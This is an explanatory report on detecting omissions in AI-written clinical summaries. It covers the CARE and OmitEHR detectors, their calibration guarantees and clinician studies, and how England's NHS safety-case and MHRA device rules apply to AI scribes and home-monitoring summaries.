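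If clinicians caught 30 of every 100 important omissions, 70 would remain in the signed notes. Adding the fact-by-fact check with separate steps would raise the total caught to about 47, assuming the clinicians and the check miss omissions independently and clinicians act on every correct flag. But if clinicians relied on the check and caught only 10 in 100 by themselves, the total would be about 32, hardly better than the 30 caught by sign-off alone.

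Clinicians could also focus on the parts of the note where serious errors are common. *One note in three* recommends checking the allergies and medicines, any examination the note describes, and whether the note includes the diagnosis the doctor gave the patient. A clinic could also list the critical facts from the transcript beside the note, so that the clinician has specific facts to look for, as the judge does in the fact-by-fact check. Nobody appears to have tested whether this would help clinicians catch more omissions, and the list could also leave something out.

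## Two Stanford detectors: finding omissions and limiting how many go unseen

In 2026, researchers at Stanford University published two detectors that show clinicians the source sentences a summary has probably left out. CARE, which Bedi and colleagues released in June, sets its thresholds so that the average share of omissions it fails to show stays below a chosen limit. OmitEHR, which Lin and colleagues released later that year, learns from past hospital summaries which facts clinicians tend to include. Bridget Lin and Nigam Shah worked on both.

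Both detectors judge source sentences one at a time. Fox and colleagues instead tested LLM judges by asking whether a whole note was complete, and most of them performed poorly.

### Two earlier detectors

In the version of MED-OMIT that Schumacher and colleagues tested, GPT-4 lists the facts in a conversation and separately suggests up to ten possible diagnoses. It then checks which facts are missing from the summary and weights them by their importance to those diagnoses. Critical facts get a weight of 1, important facts 0.5 and all others 0.1. Stephanie's missing haemoglobin result was given a weight of 1, and her trip to Vermont 0.1.

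A second weight reflects whether other facts could make up for the missing one. GPT-4 groups the facts that support or refute a diagnosis through the same bodily mechanism, and each fact in a group of n receives a weight of 1/n. Pain and swelling in the same place both suggest inflammation, so each receives 1/2, while a fact that is the only evidence of its kind receives 1. Each omission counts at the higher of its weights:

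Omission score = sum, over all omitted facts, of the higher of the importance and uniqueness weights

Stephanie's summary left out five facts with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for a score of 1.8.

Three doctors reviewed 330 facts. They agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on its importance. The importance figure may be too high, because the doctors saw GPT-4's grade before giving their own.

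EmbedKDECheck, by Oukelmoun and colleagues, takes less computation to run. It converts the source and the summary into points in a mathematical space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, then flags regions of the source that the summary does not cover. Lin and colleagues point out that it does not account for clinical importance, so a missing greeting could count as much as a missing allergy.

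A hospital could use either method to compare summarisers, but neither shows where to set the flagging threshold or how many omissions would remain unflagged at that threshold.

### How CARE scores a sentence

CARE works with any summariser and leaves the summary unchanged. Setting its thresholds requires a calibration set, which is a sample of documents with labelled omissions.

In the study, GPT-5 labeled whether each source sentence belonged in a good summary, using a human-written summary as a guide, and whether the machine-written summary covered it. A sentence that belonged in a good summary but was not covered counted as a true omission.

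New patients have no human-written summary to guide the scoring, so in everyday use a cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, scores the sentences without one. It rates each sentence five times for importance (essential = 1, relevant = 0.5, not relevant = 0) and five times for coverage (covered = 1, partial = 0.5, omitted = 0), and CARE averages the ratings.

Suppose a sentence in a hospital note records that a patient started taking a blood thinner. The sentence gets four ratings of "essential" and one of "relevant", so its importance is 0.9. It also gets three ratings of "omitted" and two of "partly covered", so its coverage is 0.2 and its non-coverage is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

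CARE highlights, or "surfaces", a sentence for the clinician only if both importance and non-coverage reach their thresholds. In one calibration on hospital records, the thresholds were 0.30 for importance and 0.05 for non-coverage, so CARE would surface the sentence about the blood thinner. The non-coverage threshold is so low that a single "partial" rating out of five, which gives a non-coverage of 0.1, is enough to pass it.

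The researchers then measured how much the thresholds missed in each document:

Loss = true omissions that CARE does not surface ÷ all true omissions in the document

If CARE surfaces eight of ten true omissions, the loss is 0.2. A document without any omissions has a loss of 0.

### Choosing the thresholds

Bedi and colleagues set a target of 15% for the average loss across all documents of the same kind. They describe this as a moderate example, not a clinical recommendation.

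Each threshold could take 21 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives 441 possible pairs. With that many, a pair could easily keep the loss below 15% on the calibration set by luck and then do worse on new documents. A developer who tried them all and chose the passing pair that surfaced the fewest sentences could end up with such a pair.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a problem of testing many hypotheses. The procedure starts from the assumption that a pair's true average loss is above the target, and approves the pair only if the calibration data provide strong evidence against that assumption. The evidence is measured by a p-value, an upper limit on the probability of seeing a loss this low in those data if the assumption were true. CARE requires a p-value of 0.05 or less.

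CARE fixes the order in which it tests the 441 threshold pairs before looking at the results. This avoids a common correction for multiple tests, which would divide 0.05 by 441 and require a p-value of about 0.0001 for every pair. CARE starts with thresholds of 0 and 0, which surface the entire source and so miss nothing, then moves towards stricter pairs until one fails. It can approve a bad pair only if it first approves the earliest bad pair in the sequence, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. From the approved pairs, CARE uses the one that surfaces the fewest sentences on average.

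This guarantees with 95% confidence that the average loss on future documents will be at most 15%, assuming that the calibration and future documents are independent draws from the same population.

The guarantee does not require a good scoring model, but a poor one leaves more sentences to review. On recorded consultations, CARE met the target by surfacing 29% of the source sentences with scores from GPT-5-mini and 84% with scores from Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model.

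### Why CARE needs at least 19 documents

With a very small calibration set, even a perfect result could be luck. Suppose the true average loss is 15% because CARE misses every omission in 15% of documents and none in the rest. Each document then has an 85% chance of a perfect result, and the chance that all of them are perfect is:

- 0.85¹⁸ = 0.054 for 18 documents
- 0.85¹⁹ = 0.046 for 19 documents

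Only the second figure is below 0.05, so CARE needs at least 19 documents to approve any thresholds for a 15% target. With fewer, it surfaces the whole source.

Nineteen calibration documents are enough only if CARE misses nothing in any of them. Larger sets allow stricter thresholds. For hospital records, CARE surfaced an average of 99 sentences per document when calibrated on 25 documents and 79 when calibrated on 100.

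### Results on five kinds of document

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on summaries by Llama-3.3-70B, a model with downloadable weights. They randomly divided each collection into calibration and test documents 100 times and averaged the results.

| Source | Sentences per source | Share surfaced | Average loss | Omissions surfaced | Documents with an unsurfaced omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
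| Chest X-ray reports | 8 | 26.4% | 2.0% | 90.4% | 2.6% |
| Consultations | 52 | 29.3% | 5.7% | 88.7% | 11.9% |
| Hospital records | 115 | 62.0% | 10.4% | 89.5% | 63.0% |
| Research articles | 169 | 72.2% | 7.4% | 92.1% | 55.9% |
| All notes from a hospital stay | 359 | 65.7% | 9.1% | 90.9% | 93.6% |

The average loss met the target for all five. It was well below 15% partly because the procedure requires a safety margin. With 350 calibration documents, a pair of thresholds passes only if its loss on those documents is about 11% or less.

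The main drawback is review workload, the amount of text a safeguard gives a clinician to check. For the three longer kinds of document, CARE surfaced 62 to 72% of the source, which came to 236 sentences for a full hospital stay. Clinicians in a later experiment spent about eight seconds per source sentence, including time spent editing the summary. At that pace, 236 sentences would take about half an hour. Hiding duplicates would help a little, since around 19% of the surfaced sentences in these records repeated something already on the list because staff had copied text from one note to the next.

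Many of the surfaced sentences are also false alarms. In 16 hospital records that clinicians checked, GPT-5 had labelled 15% of the sentences as omissions. If that share is typical, only about 16 of the 71 sentences that CARE surfaces per hospital record are true omissions.

Using both thresholds reduces the workload compared with using importance alone, which also surfaces important facts that the summary already covers. On consultations, importance alone surfaced 57% of the source, compared with 29% for both thresholds. But developers have to test the two thresholds together. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated the importance threshold and then added a coverage threshold without testing the combination, the average loss rose to between 19% and 50% because the coverage threshold removed true omissions from the list.

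The guarantee also depends on who decides what counts as an omission. Two clinicians independently labelled a sample of the documents, and the researchers recalculated the loss using each clinician's labels and the original thresholds. For hospital records, the loss was about 10% with either clinician's labels. For consultations, it was 6.7% with one clinician's labels and 21.0% with the other's, which is above the target. The samples contained only 15 or 16 documents of each kind, so these figures are imprecise. Still, a hospital that wants the guarantee to match its own doctors' definition of an omission would have to calibrate CARE on their labels.

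### What a 15% target permits

Suppose a hospital uses CARE on 20 summaries, each with five omissions. In ten of them, CARE surfaces all five omissions, so the loss is 0. In the other ten, it surfaces four and misses one, so the loss is 0.2. The average is:

(10 × 0 + 10 × 0.2) ÷ 20 = 0.10

An average loss of 10% is comfortably within the 15% target, yet half of the summaries still have an omission that CARE did not surface. (These are summaries from everyday use. As a calibration set, 20 documents with this loss would be far too few to approve the thresholds.)

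The share of affected documents can be even higher when each one has many omissions. If every summary had 20 omissions and CARE missed one in each, the average loss would be only 5%, but every summary would be affected. This explains how CARE could meet its target on full hospital stays while missing at least one omission in 94% of them.

Bedi and colleagues chose this measure because missing one sentence in a long record should not count as a complete failure. They were stricter about invented content. A separate part of CARE flags unsupported sentences in the summary and limits the chance that a summary contains even one unflagged hallucination. The same kind of limit for omissions would require CARE to surface even more of each long record.

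Documents without omissions also lower the average loss. On X-ray reports, one method that the researchers compared with CARE missed about a third of all omissions but had an average loss of only 7.6%, probably because most reports had no omissions.

The loss also ignores severity. If a summary leaves out a new blood clot and four routine details, a detector that misses only the clot has a loss of 0.2, the same as one that misses only a routine detail. In one consultation that the researchers print in full, the two labelled omissions were the doctor's remark that the patient had no vision problems and some reassurance about past operations. CARE surfaced both, which counts as a perfect result, but few doctors would have changed the patient's treatment because of them.

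A developer could give each omission a weight. If the clot had a weight of 10 and each routine detail a weight of 1, missing the clot would give a loss of 10/14, or 0.71, and missing one detail a loss of 0.07. Learn then Test would still work, because it accepts any loss between 0 and 1. Bedi and colleagues discuss a simpler version that weights whole documents, but did not use it because their data had no clinically validated severity weights. Weighting would make missed clots count for more, but it would not rule them out, because the weighted loss is still an average.

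### The study of 75 reviews

Three clinicians who co-wrote the paper tested whether CARE helps people find omissions. Each compared 25 summaries of consultations or hospital records with their sources, highlighted important source sentences that the summary left out, and edited the summary. The researchers randomly chose which reviews included CARE's flags.

| | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
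| Omissions that the clinician highlighted or CARE surfaced | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions that CARE surfaced | – | 56.7% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The increase from 50.4 to 79.0% is the study's main result, but an omission counted as found if CARE displayed it, even if the clinician ignored it. The share of omissions that clinicians highlighted themselves rose by only about 10 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). They highlighted about half of the sentences that CARE flagged. Many of the others were probably false alarms, because fewer than one in five flags was a true omission according to GPT-5's labels. The clinicians' own highlights were no more accurate.

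The edited summaries were no more complete with CARE than without it. According to GPT-5's check of 70 of them, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points in both groups. One clinician said they rewrote most summaries from scratch, which would make the flags of little use.

The study also used an earlier version of CARE, which surfaced 57% of omissions, compared with roughly 90% in the main tests. The current version might help more, but it might also surface many more sentences. Clinicians in the study saw about 25 flags per review, while CARE now surfaces 236 for a full hospital stay.

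### OmitEHR: learning from past summaries

Running CARE on a full hospital stay costs about $0.87, mostly for rating the importance of every sentence. Lin and colleagues avoid that cost by training a small model to predict importance.

The training data came from the 5,000 hospital admissions whose 2.9 million sentences the researchers had compared with clinicians' own accounts. They treated a sentence as salient if the clinician's account stated it directly or was more loosely related to it. A language model trained on medical text learned to predict salience from the sentence's wording, its position in the record, how often other notes repeated it, and the surrounding sentences.

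For a new summary, OmitEHR ranks all the sentences in the record by predicted salience and removes duplicates. An LLM then checks whether the summary covers each of the top 100, and OmitEHR lists any that are not covered. This takes under 20 seconds and costs between $0.03 and $0.13, depending on the LLM. Asking the LLM to rate every sentence as well would cost about six times as much, and the difference would grow with the length of the record.

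For each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's top ten candidates and ten from a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini rated the importance of every sentence. They did not know which system had produced which list.

| Result of the review | OmitEHR | LLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
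| Summaries with at least one omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR did better because its candidates stayed useful further down the list. If the clinicians had looked only at the first candidate for each summary, the two systems would have done about equally well.

The comparison does not show that OmitEHR is better than CARE. The LLM pipeline rated importance similarly to CARE but used a fixed cut-off of 100 sentences instead of calibrated thresholds.

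The clinicians may also have been too willing to confirm omissions. Each candidate sentence came with a short LLM-written explanation of its place in the patient's care, which may have made the sentence seem more important. The researchers included no decoys, such as sentences that the summary clearly covered, so they could not measure how often the clinicians wrongly confirmed an omission.

### Precision without recall

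In the review, which measured precision, at least one clinician confirmed 56% of OmitEHR's candidates, and both confirmed 28%. The review did not measure recall, the share of all important omissions that OmitEHR found, because the clinicians would have had to read every record in full, at about 580 sentences each. If a typical summary lacked 8 important facts, finding 5.64 of them would be a good result, but if it lacked 40, OmitEHR would have missed most of them.

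The evidence suggests that many omissions never reach the list. In 750 admissions held out of training, the top 100 sentences included only 52% of those labelled salient. This is partly because the average record had about 220 salient sentences, more than twice as many as the list could hold. A version of OmitEHR trained to find facts that the clinician's account stated directly placed 78.5% of them in the top 100. Checking the top 400 would include 92% of all salient sentences but require four times as many coverage checks.

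The labels are also uncertain. GPT-5-mini labelled sentences by whether they matched the clinicians' accounts, and its agreement with two clinicians who labelled 300 sentences was only moderate (kappa 0.45 and 0.41, compared with 0.65 between the clinicians). OmitEHR predicted GPT-5-mini's labels slightly better than GPT-5-mini did when it was given no human-written account. Against the clinicians' labels, GPT-5-mini scored higher, though the difference could be due to chance.

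A more basic limitation is that OmitEHR learns what clinicians wrote down, which is not always what they should have. If doctors at a hospital often leave out uncertainty about a diagnosis, the model will learn that such sentences have low salience and will rank them too low to be checked. The physicians' discharge summaries in San Francisco also had omissions. CARE may have the same limitation, because GPT-5 labels important sentences using a human-written summary as a guide.

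A hospital could try using OmitEHR's salience scores, which take little compute, in CARE's calibration. It would probably have to drop the limit of 100 sentences, though. If too many omissions fell outside the top 100, no choice of thresholds could bring the loss below 15%, and CARE would default to surfacing the whole record.

### Adapting the guarantee to monitoring data

Nobody appears to have tested either detector on summaries of home-monitoring data. A developer could replace the source sentences with a list of events from a day's readings, such as the rule-derived events in the dementia study, but the guarantee would need larger changes.

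Most days in a monitored home are uneventful, and CARE gives a day without omissions a loss of 0. Suppose 100 of 1,000 daily summaries each omit one critical event. A detector that surfaced nothing would have a loss of 1 on those 100 days and 0 on the other 900. Its average loss would be 10%, which meets a 15% target. To prevent this, developers would have to average the loss only over days when the summary omitted an event.

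#### Several days from one patient

CARE's calculation treats every document as independent evidence. Nineteen perfect results are reasonable evidence that a detector works if they come from 19 patients, but if they all come from one patient, they may show only that it works for that person. If the detector fails for people with an irregular pulse and the patient has a regular one, more days of that patient's data will not reveal the problem.

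*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) develops a method for grouped data, which could include several days from each of many patients. It assumes that the patients are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that the days within each patient are too. As *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes, this is a weaker condition than treating all the observations as exchangeable. But the assumption about days is still doubtful for people with dementia, because their health may decline over the months and an infection can affect several days in a row. The method also predicts ranges of likely values, so developers would have to adapt it to limit omissions.

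*Conformal Prediction* (2024), a review, describes the simpler approach of selecting one observation at random from each group and using the standard method. This avoids any assumption about the order of a patient's days, but it leaves only one calibration day per patient. The dementia dataset has 56 people, so it would provide at most 56 days, and fewer if some patients had no day with an omitted event. That could be enough for a 15% target, but a 5% target requires at least 59 days, even if the detector misses nothing, because 0.95⁵⁸ is slightly above 0.05.

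#### Changes in patients and equipment

The guarantee applies only while new data resemble the calibration data, and they may stop doing so if a monitoring service takes on sicker patients, replaces its sensors or switches to a different summariser. When Bedi and colleagues replaced Llama-3.3-70B with Gemini 2.5 Pro and recalibrated CARE, the share of each consultation it had to surface rose from 29% to 46%.

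CARE did cope well with some changes. When the researchers applied the thresholds from each of their five collections to the other four, the average loss stayed within 15% in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. The safety margin in the original thresholds probably absorbed much of the difference. But the guarantee does not cover such transfers, and home sensor data differ from all five collections, so a service would need to label recent days regularly and recalibrate.

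An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the detector fails. If the detector missed every omitted event for 10% of patients and 5% of omitted events for everyone else, the average loss would be 14.5%, assuming equal numbers of events per patient, and the service would still meet its target.

#### Events that must never go unseen

Some critical events are too dangerous for a 15% loss to be acceptable. A developer could calibrate the detector on those events alone and count any miss as a complete failure, but strict targets need a lot of data. A 1% target requires at least 299 independent examples without a single miss, a 0.1% target requires almost 3,000, and no number of examples can establish a rate of zero.

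*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) shows how to limit the average loss among the worst cases instead of among all cases. In the example with 20 summaries, the worst 10% are two summaries with a loss of 0.2 each, so this measure would be 20% instead of 10%. It would reveal a detector that works well on most days but fails badly on a few. The method still requires exchangeable data, and it would treat a missed clot like any other omission unless the loss also included severity.

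Events that a fixed rule can define do not need a statistical detector. Statistical detectors are more useful for events that are hard to define in advance, but a service will struggle to collect hundreds of labelled examples of those events.

Flagging an event also helps only if the flag reaches the person or program that sets the patient's priority. CARE displays its flags beside the source and leaves the summary unchanged, so a triage program that reads only the summary would not receive them. A developer could add the flagged sentences to the program's input, but for a long record that would mean passing on most of the source.

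## England's rules for AI summary tools: building and maintaining a safety case

A detector's test results cover only one part of a service, so someone still has to decide whether the devices, summary, alarms and nurse are safe enough together. In England's National Health Service (NHS), the organisation that uses the software records this decision in a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

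### The two clinical safety standards

The manufacturer of a health IT system follows the standard DCB0129, and the hospital, general practice or care provider that installs it follows DCB0160. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* dates the first versions to 2009 and the current ones to 2018, before language models wrote clinical notes.

Both standards use a hazard log, a working list of the ways a system could contribute to patient harm, with the causes, controls and remaining risk for each. The safety case draws on this log. A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in risk management, is responsible for the process. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the work can include running hazard workshops, judging whether the evidence supports each control, and reviewing the log and the safety case.

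NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* calls the standards "legally required", and its consultation page calls them "mandatory". The review states more precisely that health and care bodies must "have regard to" them. In English law, that generally means following a standard unless there is a good reason not to. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require full compliance, including from IT companies. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. Until new versions are published, the 2018 versions remain in force, and the duty is still only to have regard to them.

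In practice, a company that wants NHS customers has little choice but to comply with DCB0129. *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, an official advice page from the AI and Digital Regulations Service, notes that NHS buyers routinely check compliance.

Compliance after purchase is less certain. NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards in 2025, and all identified important gaps, including AI. Participants also wanted better monitoring after launch and clearer consequences for organisations that ignore the standards. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* reports on a 2026 study of why compliance is low. The study left out primary care and adult social care, so it does not show how well family doctors or home-care services comply.

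### When a summariser counts as a medical device

Medical devices must also meet rules set by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The agency's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026, covers AI scribes and similar tools in Great Britain. Whether a product counts as a medical device depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, as shown by the instructions, labels and advertising.

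A scribe that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to check is not a medical device. A tool that drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record for a clinician to edit is not one either. The same scribe becomes a device if its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A product is also a device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it orders tests without a clinician's approval. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not exempt a product if its manufacturer makes medical claims for it elsewhere.

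The guidance does not address summaries of home-sensor data, but the legal definition of a device includes software intended for monitoring disease. A summariser sold for monitoring patients' vital signs would therefore probably be a device. Software that allows direct monitoring of vital processes falls into class IIa, or class IIb if changes in the measurements could mean immediate danger. Both classes need certification by an outside body. A hospital summariser and a home-monitoring summariser could therefore face very different rules, even if they run on the same model and make the same kinds of omission.

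Checking for omissions may also raise the question of whether a tool is a medical device. The MHRA's examples of non-devices include a product that prompts clinicians about "potentially missing data" in structured records. But NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* asks suppliers to reduce the risk that users will ask a scribe to identify missing parts of a consultation, especially if the scribe is not a registered device. A reasonable reading is that software may point out an allergy that the patient mentioned but the note omits, while advising that the doctor should have asked about allergies is closer to clinical decision support.

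Products outside medical device law still need a safety case. NHS England's scribe guidance, now in its third version, lists "missing critical information" among the clinical hazards and advises buyers to ask suppliers for their rates of error and omission. It also refers buyers to a national registry of suppliers. Suppliers on the registry certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete, so a listing is weak evidence of a low omission rate.

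### Errors that patients noticed

Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, began studying AI scribes after people told its local branches about errors in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), is based on a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories from people who chose to respond to a short survey.

In several of the stories, the patient noticed an error that the clinician had missed. One patient, who was also a health professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Another person, though, said a clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones. The stories show that errors get past clinicians' checks, but accounts from 44 volunteers cannot show how often this happens. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians writing their own notes.

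Newspapers reported individual cases at the end of August. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a test result of "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the coating of the nerves. The scribe omitted "null", which produced an error of commission by leaving the patient with a false report of damage that can indicate multiple sclerosis. In another case, the summary left out a consultant's instruction to give the patient a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

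Patients are well placed to notice a wrong diagnosis or a missing instruction, but only if they know about the note. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used, though many of those appointments probably did not involve one. Patients may be less able to help in home monitoring, since someone with dementia may not remember an abnormal reading.

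Scribes could also lead patients to withhold information. Only 23% of people said they would be comfortable discussing domestic abuse with a scribe in use, compared with 48% for a routine health check. If a patient does not mention abuse, comparing the note with the transcript will not reveal the omission.

### The regulator's test of an LLM judge

The MHRA has tried out automatic checking in the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test products under its supervision. In the first round, Philips used a language model to create 4,000 artificial radiology reports, then had people and software, including an LLM judge, assess their quality.

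According to *One note in three*, the judge confused omissions with unsupported content when it assessed the reports' impressions, the short conclusions that sum up a scan. Radiologists treated the two as different faults. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) mentions only that the judge "had some limitations".

The confusion matters because the faults need different remedies. Suppose an impression leaves out a small lung nodule but everything it includes is true. If the judge reports unsupported content, the developer will look for an invented statement and find none. The developer might then add citations, which would not restore the nodule. The hazard log would also count the error under the wrong hazard, making the omission rate look lower than it was.

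The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) raises a concern about "circularity", in which a model that judges another model's output may reinforce the other's errors instead of catching them. The MHRA calls for independent validation standards and more research. A safety case that relies on an LLM judge should therefore include a test of the judge on summaries with known omissions.

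### One hazard from cause to remaining risk

A hypothetical service monitors 50 people at home, and a nurse reads one summary per person per day. About 2% of patient-days contain a critical event, or about 365 events a year. The service's clinical safety officer opens a log entry for the hazard "critical event absent from monitoring summary".

TEWV's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023), from an NHS trust in north-east England, gives a typical order of work. Staff evaluate the risk, compare possible controls, weigh the remaining risk against the benefits, put the controls in place and keep the log up to date. For this hazard, the log entry might read as follows.

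| Part of the log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Causes | Software reduces the readings to averages; the model leaves out an abnormal value or calls it normal; the event happens after the program has written the summary; the supplier changes the model |
| Effects | The nurse does not call, or a triage program assigns a low priority; treatment starts late; in the worst case, the patient dies |
| Controls | Program that adds missing events to the summary; separate alarm; link to the readings; regular audits; retest after changes |
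| Evidence | Event recall on local data; results of silent running; audit findings; incident reports |
| Remaining risk | Events that no rule defines; events that both the summary and the alarm miss |

A blood-pressure reading that was never taken needs a separate entry because it is missing from both the source and the summary, so comparing the two would not reveal it. The control might be to call any household that has sent no readings by noon.

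The scoring resembles the Geneva team's FMECA, but the officer also has to explain what the remaining risk means for patients. Suppose the summaries include 95% of critical events and the alarm catches 80% of the rest. The summaries would omit about 18 of the year's 365 events, and the alarm would catch 14 or 15 of those, leaving three or four that nobody sees on the day. The service then has to decide whether that is acceptable, which depends on the kinds of event and how many the nurses missed before the summaries were introduced.

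### Controls before and after launch

The table lists the controls in the order a service would use them. Most of the recommendations come from NHS England's scribe guidance, so they apply to a monitoring summariser only by analogy.

| Control | When | Status in England |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard log and safety case | Before launch, then kept current | Required, in the sense of "have regard to" |
| Event-recall test on local data | Before launch | Research proposal; asking the supplier for omission rates is recommended |
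| Silent running | Before launch | Optional; the MHRA has used a similar method in the AI Airlock |
| Alarm that bypasses the summary | Throughout use | Research proposal for this purpose |
| Access to the source | Throughout use | Buyers should ask whether users can review the transcript |
| Clinician's review | Every summary | Recommended |
| Sampled audits | Throughout use | Recommended, without a set sample size |
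| Incident reports | After an error | Required of device manufacturers for serious incidents; recommended for NHS users |
| Retest after a model change | At each change | Reviewing changes is recommended; repeating the event-recall test is a research proposal |
| Omission detectors such as CARE and OmitEHR | Throughout use | Research proposal |

An event-recall test on local data would follow the method of the dementia study, but clinicians at the service should add events that fixed limits miss. The test should also use the service's own devices and prompts, because a supplier's result may come from patients who measure their blood pressure more often or from software that prepares the data differently.

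In silent running, the software writes summaries of current patients, but nurses do not see the summaries and work as before. Staff can compare the summaries with the readings and what the nurses found. The AI Airlock's hospital tests worked similarly, with clinicians using the AI alongside normal care but not basing decisions on it. Silent running can reveal problems that tests on old data miss, such as readings that arrive after the daily summary. It cannot show whether nurses will stop checking the readings once they have a summary.

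Over-reliance on AI needs checking after launch. In another AI Airlock project, the company Newton's Tree monitored the use of AI across 180 reports at two hospitals and found a pattern of over-reliance at one of them. Tiredness, time pressure, distraction and level of experience contributed.

The separate alarm can alert the nurse to an event that the summary omits, although it can also add many false alerts, as the calculation for parallel alarms showed. The alarm also fits the MHRA's advice to manufacturers to reduce risks through design first, then through other protective measures, with warnings as the weakest option, such as a line under each summary telling the nurse to check the readings.

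Links from the summary to the readings can't lead to an omitted event, because the summary has no sentence about it to link from. The citations in the Stanford drafts have the same limit. A list of the day's abnormal readings, each marked as present in the summary or missing from it, would show the nurse where to look.

For audits, NHS England wants organisations to collect and analyse their own monitoring data instead of relying on the manufacturer's. Auditors need the source material and a random sample of days, as in the search for patients missed in triage.

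Incident reports can show what kinds of omission happen, but not how often they happen. Device manufacturers must report serious incidents to the MHRA, including those that might have led to death or a serious decline in health. NHS staff can report incidents through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme or the national patient-safety system. The AI Airlock report concludes that users and manufacturers underuse the MHRA's reporting systems.

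### What 300 events without a miss can prove

If the service tests the summariser on 300 critical events and it reports every one, the true miss rate could still be about 1%. A summariser with that miss rate would have a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 0.05, of reporting all 300. The same 0.05 threshold gave CARE its minimum of 19 documents.

For *n* events without a miss, the highest miss rate still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is:

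Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A quick approximation is 3 divided by *n*.

| Events tested, none missed | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 122 | 2.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The formula assumes the events are independent, so 300 events from 50 people provide less assurance than one event from each of 300 people.

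At about one event a day, the invented service would need ten months to collect 300 events. NHS England limits scribe pilots to four months, long enough to collect about 122. Suppliers must still comply with NHS England's requirements during a pilot.

The total can hide weak evidence about the most dangerous events. If only 15 of the 300 were episodes of low oxygen, the tool could report all 15 and still have a true miss rate as high as 18% for low oxygen. The service could add older recordings of such episodes to the test, or rely on the alarm for them and say so in the safety case.

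A random audit of 300 days provides much less assurance than a test on 300 critical events. Critical events occur on 2% of days, so the audit would include only about six. If the auditors found no omissions, up to 1% of all days could still have one. That would be about 180 of the year's 18,250 days, equal to about half of the 365 critical events.

In the AI Airlock, AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, which bases its answers on official treatment guidelines, produced no hallucinations in 436 answers, while a model without that support produced 23. By the same formula, SmartGuideline's true hallucination rate could be as high as 0.7%. The hallucination count also doesn't measure what the answers left out.

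### When the supplier changes the model

A new model can make earlier evidence out of date. On the day of the joint announcement about device status, NHS England and the MHRA wrote to NHS leaders, advising boards to secure contract rights to audit products and manage changes, including when the supplier updates the AI model (NHS England, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, 2026).

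A service first has to know that the model has changed. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three scribes, so they could identify the products only by the dates they collected the notes. A contract could require the supplier to give notice of each change and keep the old version available until the retest is complete.

A new model that misses 3% of critical events still has a 22% chance of missing none in a test of 50 such events, so a small retest is easy to pass. The service can learn more from the same data by running both the old and new models on it and examining every event that only one of them reports. It should also add past failures to the test set, along with recent days of data that the supplier has not seen, because the supplier could otherwise improve the score by adjusting the prompt to familiar cases.

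### The American approach to urgent decisions

US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, but only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses patterns or signals from measuring devices. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats urgency as a reason the exemption may not apply, because a clinician making a time-critical decision may not have time for an independent review.

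The FDA therefore gives more weight than the MHRA's scribe guidance does to whether the user can realistically check the software. A product that warned nurses of an emergency from a stream of vital signs would probably be a medical device in both countries. But a clinician who reviews only the stated reasons for a recommendation will not find a reading that the software left out, even with plenty of time.

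### Lighter or stricter rules

Supporters of lighter rules can cite a study of nine London NHS services, described by Healthwatch England, in which scribes shortened appointments and gave patients and doctors more time to interact. Certification takes time and money that small companies may struggle to spare, and it could delay updates that reduce omissions. The industry body techUK, in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), welcomed the MHRA's guidance for its clarity.

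Tim Cooper, a family doctor and clinical director at the scribe company Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, not regulation. Heidi would bear some of the cost of stricter rules. Training may help clinicians catch errors visible in the note, but they still need the source, or a good memory of the consultation, to notice an omission.

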